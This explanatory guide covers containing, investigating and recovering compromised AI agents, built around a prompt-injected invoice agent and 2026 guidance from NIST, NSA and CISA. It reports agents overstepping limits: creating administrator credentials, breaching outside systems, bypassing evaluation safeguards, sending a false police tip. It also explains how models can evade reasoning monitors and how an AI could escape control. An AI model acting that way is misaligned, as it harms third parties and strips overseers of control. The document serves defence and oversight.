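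Actions involving money or data can usually wait, but a message to a customer during an outage may be useless an hour later. For urgent actions, the company can require a second check instead of a fixed delay. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" setting for Codex, in which another model examines tool calls that need special permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested.

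A ten-second check would barely delay a large payment, but it would add hours if it ran before each of thousands of file reads. The company should reserve slow checks for actions it cannot undo. Several reversible actions can also add up to irreversible harm, as when an agent copies small parts of a customer list and then emails them out.

### Credentials that expire and limits on speed

Short-lived credentials limit the delay when a service cannot cancel a token immediately or the company has forgotten that the token exists. If the company blocks Reader's token renewals at a random moment, a one-hour token will remain usable for another 30 minutes on average, and a five-minute token for another two and a half minutes.

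In the July incident, some agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Agents at OpenAI could later create new administrator credentials for themselves, so even very short expiry times would not have kept them out. Expiry works only as long as the agent doesn't control the system that issues credentials.

Rate limits reduce *a*, the number of actions an agent can take, and can also reduce *β*, the rate at which a compromise spreads. In the exponential formula, halving *β* has the same effect on growth as halving the delay. If a limit on messages made compromises double every 40 seconds instead of every 20, a two-minute delay would multiply them by 8 instead of 64.

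Moore and colleagues discuss a similar limit on how quickly a computer can contact new machines. This limit could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten with little effect on most legitimate traffic, but the worm would still spread exponentially. If the spread between agents slowed tenfold, the doubling time in the earlier example would rise from 20 to 200 seconds. The operator would then have nearly five minutes to quarantine each agent before it compromised another, so a quarantine that takes 35 seconds, which was too slow before, could end the outbreak.

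Limits on speed do little to prevent harm from a single action. The payments agent could keep to a limit of one transfer an hour and still send £48,000 to the attacker. The company also needs a limit on value, such as no more than £2,000 a day to any account it has been paying for less than a month. A legitimate new supplier with a larger invoice would have to wait for a person to approve the payment.

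## Whether to watch a suspect agent or stop it

When the company traced the false account number to Reader at 9.50, it stopped the agent at once. It could have left Reader running, in its real environment or in a sandbox, to see what it did next. Security teams faced the same choice with human intruders long before anyone used AI agents. An agent makes the choice easier in one respect, because the operator can stop it, copy it and run the copy later.

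### The argument for watching

The argument for watching has four premises:

1. Stopping the agent loses evidence.
2. Its further behaviour would reveal the cause of the compromise, any accomplices, or access that the operator hasn't found.
3. A sandbox prevents harm in the meantime.
4. The knowledge is worth what it costs to get.

Ending a suspect agent's process loses a lot of evidence, but freezing and copying the agent loses little. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, from 2012, says that an early snapshot of a system may help identify the problem more than almost anything else responders could do at that stage. Letting the agent run also changes the evidence, because it overwrites its notes and its harness compresses its history, so even an operator who plans to watch should take a copy first. Watching can reveal evidence that was never on the machine, but only when somebody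 outside the agent is involved. For example, if a thief is using Payments' token, no copy of Payments will show what the thief plans to do.

The second premise combines finding the cause, finding accomplices and finding hidden access. The cause is usually something the agent has already read, so logs are a better place to look for it than the agent's next move. A fault in the model's weights is an exception, since there may be no document to find. Accomplices and hidden access are better reasons to watch, but in 2012 NIST was doubtful even about these, saying that identifying an attacking machine can be slow and futile, and can distract responders from limiting the damage.

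The best argument for watching a suspect agent is that it may reveal how far the break-in extends. An operator who stops one compromised agent but misses two others has warned the attacker without removing them. In NIST's current incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) say that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue unnoticed. They also say that if a highly sophisticated attacker's full methods remain unknown, the organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system. A few hours of observation could cost far less. But the operator can also search logs and shared memory for other victims, or pause every similar agent at the same time, without keeping the suspect running.

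Whether a sandbox prevents harm depends on what the agent can still reach and how good it is at escaping. A sandbox does nothing about a transfer the agent has already booked or a false entry that Planner has already read. It also takes up responders' time while tainted work is still moving through the company. These objections are much weaker if the operator closes every real channel and traces the tainted work before starting the sandbox, unless the agent can break through the boundary.

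The last premise is a matter of expected costs. Suppose there is a probability *q* that watching reveals something useful which the saved evidence would not, and that this prevents a loss *V*. There is also a probability *f* that the sandbox fails, causing damage *F*, and the exercise costs *K* in staff time and computing. Watching is worthwhile when

*qV* > *fF* + *K*.

Information counts towards *V* only if the company would act on it. If the company has already decided to rebuild Reader and check every supplier's account number, learning which number Reader would have changed next would not prevent any harm.

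### NIST's advice on human attackers

The 2012 guide gives six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. Most of them favour stopping Reader immediately:

| Criterion | How it applies to Reader |
|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | Another transfer could go out within minutes |
| Need to preserve evidence | Ending the process would lose unsaved notes; freezing it would not |
| Availability of services | Suppliers can wait a day for someone to read their invoices |
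| Time and resources needed | Freezing takes about two minutes; the sandbox isn't ready until 11.00 |
| Effectiveness | Freezing Reader is only partial containment, because the false number has already spread |
| Duration of the solution | The freeze can last until a replacement is ready |

The guide says that some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, usually to gather more evidence, and that responders should discuss this with their legal department first. It says they should not monitor the attacker in any other way. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system to attack someone else. The attacker may also gain more access in the meantime.

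OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports the warning about access. Its responders left the message-sharing agents connected for eight days, though not in order to observe them, and by the end of that time the agents had administrator access to the repository.

Nelson and colleagues kept sandbox redirection, the advice to consult lawyers and the warning that deliberate delay can be dangerous, but their recommendations on responding to incidents no longer include the ban on other ways of watching or the sentence about liability. These omissions don't mean NIST now approves of leaving an intruder in place, because the 2025 revision dropped much of the older practical detail. Its introduction explains that methods change too often for a single fixed document. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more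 thoroughly, but let them decide how.

The two versions also describe the sandbox differently. In 2012 NIST called redirection a form of containment, whereas Nelson and colleagues say it delays containment. Both can be right. Redirecting an intruder to a decoy delays containment if the intruder still has a working password for the real system. But if the operator has already closed every real channel, as the company did with Reader, it delays only the cleanup.

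### The 2026 practices for AI agents

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 favour stopping the agent much more strongly. The response steps listed in The National Law Review include automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and investigating whether those agents were involved or had the same control failure. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should also have a shutdown policy for cases where a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. An operator following that advice would end a sandbox run as soon as its recording stopped, even if the agent had done nothing suspicious.

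None of the listed steps involves keeping a suspect agent running to see what it does, but the practices don't forbid it, and they build on the 2025 guide, which allows redirection. The agencies seem to expect investigators to learn what they need from preserved evidence. Operators should keep whatever the investigation needs of the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), environment and logs. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the suspect's family should cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the suspect's fault.

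This fits the agencies' main audience. A laboratory that trains a model owns the weights and can run the same model again later. The invoice company probably rents its model from a provider, who may change or withdraw it. The company can record the exact version but cannot preserve the weights, so it has more reason to run its tests promptly or ask the provider to keep that version available.

Pausing similar agents at the same time also partly reduces the risk of warning an attacker. If the company has five agents reading invoices and pauses all five together, any other compromised agent among them has no time to react. This interrupts more work than necessary when only one is compromised, so a brief, reversible pause is better than shutting them all down. The company still has to find any hidden script or stolen token, because pausing the agents doesn't disable either.

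The May guidance from CISA (2026) and its foreign partners also supports accepting late payments in order to stop Reader. Its main instruction, as quoted by the company TinyFish, is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This instruction doesn't settle whether to study a copy of Reader afterwards. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports further CISA guidance on attacks that use AI.

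NIST has not yet adapted its general guide to AI. According to the agency's workshop report, as quoted by MeriTalk, traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

### What a saved copy can show

An operator can study a saved agent in two ways. Investigators can read its state and logs without running anything, or they can run copies of it with substitutes for the real systems. The table compares these with keeping a live attacker busy in a decoy:

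| Question | Reading the saved state | Running copies | Watching a live attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read and do? | Usually, if the logs are complete | Can test a suspected cause | Adds little |
| What would it have done next? | Only if it had written down a plan | A range of likely actions | The attacker's actual choices, until they notice |
| Are other agents involved? | Past messages and shared entries | Any agents it tries to contact | Any agents the attacker uses |
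| How will the attacker react? | No | No | Yes |

The simplest way to run a copy is to give the model the input it had when the company froze it, let it produce its next request, and not carry that request out. If Reader's next request is to change a second supplier's account number, investigators learn what it was about to do without any risk that a tool call escapes. Only if they want to see the step after that do they need the sandbox's substitutes, to supply a reply to the request.

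The variation in a model's outputs, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, can also help investigators who run many copies. If Reader would email the attacker in only 5% of runs from its saved state, watching the original once would probably miss it. If the copies' choices are independent, at least one of *n* copies will send the email with probability

1 − 0.95^*n*.

With 60 copies, that is about 95%. A human attacker can't go back to 9.50 and make the choice again. The copies show what Reader might have done and how often, but not what it would have done that morning. If they all recognise the sandbox and behave well, running more won't help.

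A saved copy therefore gives most of the benefit of live observation when the cause is in the agent's input, memory or weights, but much less when a person elsewhere is making the decisions. It may also miss behaviour that depends on the outside world, such as instructions that the agent downloads each night from a website that will be gone by next week. If investigators find the address of such a site, they can save its content from a separate machine, without letting Reader visit it.

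Reading a copy's output also has some risk. Under the October practices, operators should treat a monitored model's output as possibly containing attacks on the monitors, according to the National Law Review. Text from a compromised agent could contain a prompt injection aimed at an AI system that reads it for the investigators. The company should keep any such system away from tools and credentials, as it does with Reader.

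### When stopping the agent does the damage

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. In an example NIST gave in 2012, a compromised machine runs a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. When responders disconnect the compromised machine, the next contact fails, and the program may then overwrite or encrypt everything on the disk.

The company reduced this risk by freezing Reader before cutting the network, but it froze only the harness. Another program on the same server could still have detected the lost connection. If the company suspects such a trap, it should pause the whole machine so nothing on it can react. This is easy on a virtual machine, whose complete state the operator can save while it is paused.

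Pausing the agent doesn't help if the waiting program is somewhere else. Suppose an attacker has put a script on the ledger's server that deletes the accounts if Reader writes nothing to the shared memory for ten minutes. Freezing Reader would start the countdown. If the company knows about the script, it should remove the script before freezing Reader, or write harmless entries in Reader's name until it can. This is a reason to imitate the agent's signals, but not to keep the agent running. If the company doesn't know about the script, its best protection is a backup of the ledger that nothing on that server can delete.

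NIST did not say how often such traps occur, and the 2025 recommendations on response omit the example. Interrupting a service that people depend on is probably a more common harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation which can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. This is one of the better arguments for observation, because an hour spent confirming that only Reader is affected could prevent a day's stoppage of the other agents. But the provenance records described earlier can often show this sooner.

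If people need a service, its operator should have a replacement ready and should rarely leave a suspect agent in charge. If an agent schedules a hospital's staff, for example, the hospital can go back to the last schedule that a person approved and have someone make changes by hand. Stopping an agent is harder when it is partway through a task such as moving patient records between two databases, because stopping at the wrong moment could leave both incomplete. The operator could check every call while the agent finishes its current step, then freeze it at the next safe point. This short delay is for safety, and the operator should not extend it to gather evidence.

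### Leaks, personal data and liability

Watching has its own risks. The gateway may leak, as the malware research farm did when it let a single test message out. The sandbox also contains copies of the data that makes it convincing. Reader's mailbox holds suppliers' bank details and employees' names, and each sandbox run may send them to the model's provider again.

The 2012 guide recommends capturing only the network traffic that matches set criteria, partly to avoid collecting other people's information, and notes that some organisations make responders get permission first. This conflicts with the need to record everything an agent does in a sandbox. The company can reduce the conflict by replacing real people's details with invented ones, though this makes the sandbox less realistic because Reader's notes may mention the real details. It can also delete the recordings once the investigation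 and any legal proceedings are over. The National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how to preserve evidence while meeting their privacy duties, including the duty to keep no more data than necessary.

Third parties face a different risk if the company delays telling them. Somebody owns the false account, and the supplier whose details Reader changed may have other customers under the same attack. Under the October practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. Investigators may want to delay the warning so that an attacker doesn't learn of the investigation, but the supplier needs it now. Notification can be slow even without that reason. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of the 2026 breaches.

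The guidance may make the legal requirements seem clearer than they are. Existing laws require some organisations to report certain incidents, and an operator cannot put off a legal deadline to keep watching an agent. The liability warning in NIST's 2012 guide is advice about a legal risk and does not establish that a court would hold an operator liable. The 2025 revision is voluntary for private organisations. The October practices are also voluntary, and The National Law Review notes that the document expressly says it is not legal or compliance guidance.

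In the same article, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green predict that the October practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its agents reasonably. This is plausible because a court may consider the government's recommendations when deciding what was reasonable. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

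A company that chooses to watch should expect questions about the decision later, so it should record who approved the run, what they hoped to learn, which channels were closed and when the run had to end. The National Law Review suggests conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, because the October practices don't address whether an investigation's findings stay confidential in court.

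### Matching the response to the danger

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a way to match the response to an incident's cause and severity. It covers only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and first separates those where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. A response plan helps only when control can be regained, so the other cases require measures taken in advance, such as physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure.

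Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, control is lost through the way systems interact, as when many agents compete for resources faster than people can intervene. Each kind has three classes of response:

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, using other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxing, points where a person has to approve |
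| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, separating infrastructure that crosses borders |

Circuit-breakers are used for accidental incidents. They act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts when a stock market falls too fast. Breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem. But an adversary adapts to each measure, so people have to authorise stronger measures step by step and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

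The scheme depends on responders already knowing which kind of incident they have, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope. The operator often won't know for days. They can still use Class 0, because isolating a single agent quickly and reversibly suits both kinds of incident, and they can work out the cause while the agent is frozen.

Gruetzemacher also treats containing the threat and removing it as separate steps. A system may survive while contained, but responders have to neutralise it before they relax the containment, or the danger returns. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other machines, or might persuade someone to release it. Responders can therefore study the system between the two steps, provided that nobody relaxes the containment to learn more.

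Invoice fraud is far less serious than even Class 0 in a scheme for catastrophes. But the scheme's two main considerations, how much harm is possible and whether the opponent adapts, also distinguish smaller cases from one another.

### Three cases

The table applies the earlier inequality to three cases. All the figures are invented.

| Who or what the operator would watch | Expected benefit (*qV*) | Expected cost (*fF* + *K*) |
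|---|---|---|
| A copy of the injected invoice agent | 20% × £48,000 = £9,600 | 1% × £50,000 + £2,000 = £2,500 |
| A thief with stolen credentials | 50% × £100,000 = £50,000 | 10% × £200,000 + £10,000 = £30,000 |
| A highly capable agent acting on its own | 50% × £10 million = £5 million | 1% × £1 billion + £100,000 = £10.1 million |

The company should stop the injected invoice agent and study a copy, because it can learn as much from the copy as from leaving the original connected. The attacker's instructions are in the invoice, so the company should first read it, including the hidden text. If that explains everything Reader did, *q* falls close to zero and there is no point in building a sandbox. If Reader also did something the invoice doesn't mention, running the copy a few times with and without the hidden text could show whether a second document was involved.

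The case for live observation is strongest when credentials have been stolen. If someone is using Payments' tokens from an unknown address, a copy of Payments won't reveal who they are or what else they have. The company should still cancel the bank token at once, because leaving it active to see where the money goes is the kind of watching that NIST ruled out in 2012. The bank could in theory pretend to accept transfers, but it would have to agree, and the company couldn't control how well the bank did it.

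The token for the shared memory is different, because the company runs that system. After taking legal advice, it could redirect requests made with this token to an imitation memory containing no real bank details, and watch what the thief looks for. If the thief then tries a third credential that nobody knew was missing, the company learns something that no saved copy would have shown. But the thief will probably notice that the bank token has stopped working, so the time for useful watching may be short. The company should set a limit of a few hours and stop sooner if the recording fails or the thief tries to reach anyone else. If the chance of the decoy failing were 20% instead of 10%, the expected cost would equal the expected benefit.

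A highly capable agent acting on its own is the hardest case, because the evidence is very valuable but collecting it is very dangerous. There may be no malicious document to find, so the agent's behaviour could be the best clue to what is wrong with the model. But the agent may also be able to find a flaw in the sandbox. Given the figures in the table, watching is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 0.5%, and nobody can reliably measure such a small probability for an agent that is better than its operators at finding flaws.

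The operator should therefore stop the agent, pause others on the same model and begin by examining the saved records. Next, it can ask the model for single actions without carrying them out. Longer runs should come last, on machines with no connection to anything else. NIST, NSA and CISA set a similar limit on tests in which AI agents attack an operator's own controls, allowing them only where actions outside the agent's task could not harm critical systems.

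This order of work assumes that the agent will stop when told to. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. The drill should involve agents working as a team, because in July OpenAI's agents did something together that a test of one agent would have missed. An operator that has never run such a drill should not count on being able to end a sandbox run when it wants to.

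## Releasing, rebuilding or retiring the agent

By the afternoon the company has a frozen Reader, several sandbox copies and a replacement that has been handling the real invoices. It now has to decide what happens to Reader. An agent can leave quarantine in three ways:

| Way out | What the operator does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Restores the agent's access and lets it continue from its saved state | An innocent explanation for the alert, which records outside the agent's control confirm, and no tainted material in its state |
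| Rebuild | Makes a new agent for the same job from components it has checked, and keeps the old one as evidence | A known cause, and tests showing that the new agent and its controls deal with it |
| Retire | Ends the agent permanently and gives its job to people, simpler software or a different agent | Only that the operator can't find or fix the cause at a reasonable cost |

Release needs stronger evidence than quarantine did. If *p* is the probability that the agent is still compromised, *L* the loss it could cause and *R* the cost of rebuilding it, release is the cheaper choice only when

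*pL* < *R*.

This assumes that rebuilding removes the danger. With *L* at £48,000 and *R* at £300, *p* has to be below about 0.6%. A flagged session in the earlier example had a 4.5% chance of being compromised, so the company would need new evidence that is about 7.6 times as likely to come from a healthy agent as from a compromised one. A calm run in the sandbox isn't enough, because it was only about 1.8 times as likely to come from a healthy agent. A call to the supplier could be enough if the company uses a phone number it already had, not one from the invoice.

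### Why a restart is not a rebuild

Restarting an agent clears the text in its model's current input and little else. The causes of most compromises survive:

| What survives | How it causes harm again | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned memory | The harness puts the false entry into the new run's input | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it |
| A changed tool | The agent loads the altered program or description again | Reinstalling a version that the operator has checked |
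| A live credential | A thief goes on using a copy, with or without the agent | Cancelling it and issuing a new one |
| A weakness in the model | Every copy can follow the same hidden instructions | Changing the model, or limiting what a misled agent can do |

The weakness in the model is the easiest to overlook. Reader's replacement probably runs on the same model, so it could follow instructions in the same hidden text. Until the company knows what happened, the replacement should not be able to change suppliers' account numbers.

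### Recovery under the October practices

Under the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, operators should verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. The National Law Review describes the recovery steps, which begin with rebuilding from verified baselines, meaning saved versions of components that the operator has reason to trust. The examples given are model weights, harness code, tool configurations and container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Reader's memory needs the same treatment, although it isn't among those examples.

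To verify a file, the company can compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compare it with the hash it recorded when it approved the file. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that it was safe when approved. The baseline must also predate the compromise, not just the alert. If someone poisoned the agent's memory in March and the alert came in June, a backup from May would still contain the poisoned memory.

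The operator then patches any vulnerability the agent exploited, or reports it to whoever can. Before restarting, the operator tests the monitors, logs, lists of approved destinations, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms, rather than just reading their settings. For example, it can order a stop during a harmless test job and measure how long the job keeps acting, or have a test program contact an unapproved address to see whether the gateway blocks it. OpenAI's training run in September had an automatic stop that failed when the company needed it.

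The agencies also want evidence that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, and suggest replaying its trajectory. The company can do this in two ways, which test different things:

- It can send Reader's recorded tool calls through the new controls. The calls are the same every time, so the variation in a model's outputs doesn't matter. This tests the controls.
- It can give the rebuilt Reader the original invoice and see what it does. This tests the agent, and the company needs many runs because the result may vary.

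Anthropic has run a test similar to the first kind of replay. In October it reported cases in which its models had misused real websites during internal evaluations. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company tested its automatic detection and blocking tools on those cases, and they blocked all of them. The tools needed to pass this test, but passing it is weak evidence that they will block the next case, which may look different from the ones Anthropic already knew about. The company has also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one earlier measure, a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

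Tests of the agent can miss rare failures. To be 95% sure that the rebuilt Reader obeys hidden instructions in fewer than 0.1% of malicious invoices, the company would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Even then, an attacker could write an invoice unlike any it had tested. The company should therefore rely mainly on controls that work even when Reader is fooled.

Some risk will remain, and the agencies ask operators to document the risk they accept and the decision to restart. Reader's operators might record that hidden text could still mislead it, but that a person now has to confirm every change of account number. The Vanguard USA reports that work should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. A named manager who has to sign the record is more likely to ask whether anyone tested the control.

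A company that uses a vendor's agent should replay the incident on its own. TechRadar advises customers to treat a vendor's assurance that it has fixed the model as a first step. They should then check that their own monitors would have caught the sequence of events, and review each of the agent's permissions again.

### Recovery during training

If an incident happens during training, the model may learn from it. The practices recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make future bad behaviour harder to detect.

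Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach an agent to get around restrictions, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. For example, an agent might get around a network restriction, find the answer to its task online and score full marks. If the laboratory closes the gap but keeps that run in the training data, training still rewards the model for getting around restrictions. The laboratory should discard the affected runs, return to a checkpoint from before the incident and correct the scoring. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward its models for working around tool restrictions.

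Punishing the behaviour can make it harder to detect. If the laboratory lowers the model's score whenever a monitor finds a suspicious plan in its reasoning, the model can improve its score by giving up such plans or by continuing to make them without writing them down. The monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases. To tell them apart, the laboratory needs another measure that has never affected the model's score, such as a second monitor or logs of what the agent did.

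### The Coalition for Secure AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute

Two broader frameworks for AI incidents also cover recovery. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, is the more practical. Under this framework, responders find the root cause, retrain or patch the model, clean the data, and replace keys and tokens. They then test the system against set standards for performance, robustness and fairness before it goes live again. Those tests matter for a retrained model because they show whether it works well in general. They are weaker evidence of whether Reader would fall for the same invoice, so the company would still need the replay.

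The coalition also advises feeding material from incidents into later training, which could conflict with training-safe recovery. A model trained on records of its own escapes might learn not to escape, or it might learn only to avoid the signs that gave it away. A laboratory can follow both recommendations if it trains on some incidents and reserves the others and at least one monitor for testing only.

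In the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute offers a way of thinking about incidents and leaves detailed procedures to later guides. It rates a system on observability, meaning how well people can see what it is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how precisely they can limit the effects. This gives four combinations, which the institute uses to assess how prepared an organisation is. They also work as a rough guide to leaving quarantine:

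| | The operator can limit the agent precisely | The operator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator can explain what happened** | Release or rebuild | Keep the agent in quarantine until better controls exist |
| **The operator cannot** | Rebuild with very few permissions, or retire | Retire |

The institute prefers local containment to stopping a whole system, and wants AI to help judge how far an incident extends. It also envisages systems that use AI to rebuild themselves in response to unexpected behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with verified baselines, because nobody has tested the rebuilt system. The AI could instead propose changes for the operator to test before putting them into use.

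### Reconciling the sandbox with the real world

An agent that has worked in a sandbox has false information in its memory. The copy of Reader that started at 11.00 has a note that the company paid a £12,500 invoice at 11.06. If that copy went back to work, it would treat the invoice as settled and the supplier would never be paid. The company should discard every sandbox copy once it has saved the recordings, and release only the frozen original, which has no memory of the sandbox. An operator that kept no original has to go through the gateway's log and mark each simulated action in the agent's memory as not done.

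The frozen original has the opposite problem, because it has no record of what happened after 9.50. Since then, the replacement has read new invoices and answered some of them. If Reader processes them again, the company may pay twice. Someone has to mark that work as finished before Reader restarts, and the payment system should reject a second payment with the same invoice number.

The company needs to sort quarantined messages before delivering them. Some have expired, such as a request to Planner for a payment that went out at midday. Others are tainted, and those addressed to Reader may contain more of the attacker's instructions. The company can deliver the rest with their original timestamps, so that recipients don't mistake old messages for new ones.

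People who relied on the agent's output are harder to find than other agents that did. A provenance graph may show that Records read a false number, but not that a manager copied the number into a spreadsheet or told a supplier by phone that the money was on its way. The company should send a correction to everyone who could have seen the output, stating which facts were wrong and for how long.

Stopping the agent may also have caused damage. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and that containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. The company should therefore look for half-finished work, such as an invoice that Reader had marked as read but not filed, as well as false work.

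### If Reader was compromised

Suppose investigators find the hidden text in the invoice and test copies of Reader with and without it. The copies file the false account number in 18 of 20 runs with the original invoice, and in none of 20 runs with the hidden text removed. The company then understands the cause well enough to rebuild Reader. If the copies had also filed the false number without the hidden text, the company would not know what to fix and should retire Reader.

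The new Reader gets a checked copy of the harness, new tokens and a cleaned memory. Reader can now only propose a change of account number, and a person confirms the change by calling the supplier. When the company replays Reader's recorded calls, the shared memory blocks the attempt to mark the false number as confirmed. In a separate test, the company replays Payments' request for £48,000, and the permission layer holds it.

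The company still has to retire the old Reader. It deletes the agent's accounts and scheduled jobs and removes it from the other agents' contact lists, because a forgotten credential is more dangerous once nobody expects to see it in use. The company also asks the supplier whether the invoice was genuine, since the attacker may have added hidden text to a real bill or invented the whole thing.

### If Reader is cleared

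Suppose instead that the invoice contained no hidden text. The supplier really has changed banks, confirms the new account by phone and points to a letter that the company filed the week before. Reader worked correctly, and the alert was false.

The company first stops the replacement so that two agents don't process the same mail. It then restores Reader's accounts and its five-minute mail check, tells it what has happened since 9.50, and withdraws the notice telling the other agents to ignore it. Reader can read invoices again immediately, but it can write to the shared memory only after someone has reviewed its first few results. A timer would restore that permission even if nobody had reviewed them. Finally, a person adds the supplier's new account to the approved list so that the next payment doesn't set off the same alarm.

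The unfinished business differs between the two outcomes:

| Item | Reader compromised | Reader cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The £48,000 transfer that the bank is holding | Cancel it, and pay the old account if the bill is genuine | Ask the bank to send it |
| The noon transfer, which the company cancelled | Leave it cancelled and check whether a real bill lies behind it | Book it again if it pays a separate bill |
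| The ledger entry for £48,000 | Reverse it | Correct the payment date |
| The £12,500 invoice "paid" in the sandbox | Still unpaid; pay the old account if the bill is genuine | Still unpaid; pay the new account |
| The new account number in the shared memory | Delete it and restore the old one | Keep it, with a note of who confirmed it |

### Telling outside parties

If Reader was compromised, the company should tell the supplier and the bank on the first day, before it has finished rebuilding. Under the October practices, a laboratory whose agents reach other people's systems should notify those affected, give their responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with model developers and providers of evaluations and infrastructure. After making any report the law requires, it can voluntarily send details to the AI centres at NIST and NSA. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies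 want public disclosure, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why they happened. For example, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic explains that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. With that explanation, other laboratories can check their own instructions for the same gap.

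Statements from those involved support TechRadar's figures of 72 days for the police tip and 84 days for OpenAI's breach of an Australian government health statistics portal, but the two figures measure different things:

| Incident | Agent's action | Developer found it | Affected party heard | Time to find | Time to notify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | About 58 days | About 26 days | 84 days |
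| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the Australian dates of access and notice, and News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that gives the date of discovery. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports the dates for the tip from a police statement. TechRadar's 72 days therefore end when Anthropic discovered the tip, while its 84 days end when OpenAI sent notice. From start to finish, the two delays were almost equal, and most of each passed before the developer knew anything was wrong. TechRadar gives no exact dates for Google's four-month delay, so it is unclear when the companies that Gemini breached heard about the breaches.

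ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying that it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". The need to check facts is a reason to word the first notice cautiously, but it does not justify waiting four weeks to send it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the company should have handled its response better. OpenAI had sent the notice to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the department took another five days to report the breach to Australia's cyber security centre. A laboratory should know whom to call before an incident occurs, and an organisation that could be affected should publish a contact that someone monitors.

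Affected organisations often find out only when someone tells them. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Anthropic found three break-ins after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, and that two of the organisations it contacted had noticed nothing. It recommends that evaluators record each run's configuration, so that when they discover a fault they can work out which runs and which outsiders it affected.

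TechRadar complains more broadly that the October practices serve laboratories better than victims. Its author helped found a company that sells security services to potential victims, but the complaint is largely fair. Victims can expect a notice and a transcript under the practices, but can't demand them because the document is voluntary. The practices also offer little help with what to do next. They ask a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to cancel its own tokens and search for anything the agent left behind, such as new accounts, altered code or notes for other agents. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that companies decide in advance whom to call if a vendor's test breaches their systems, what to ask for and what they owe their customers.

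They should also keep their logs longer. TechRadar says companies typically keep them for 90 days, which would have left the Australian department only six days to save its records of the first access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of Anthropic's models got into outside systems in January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August, when 90-day logs of the incident would already have been gone.
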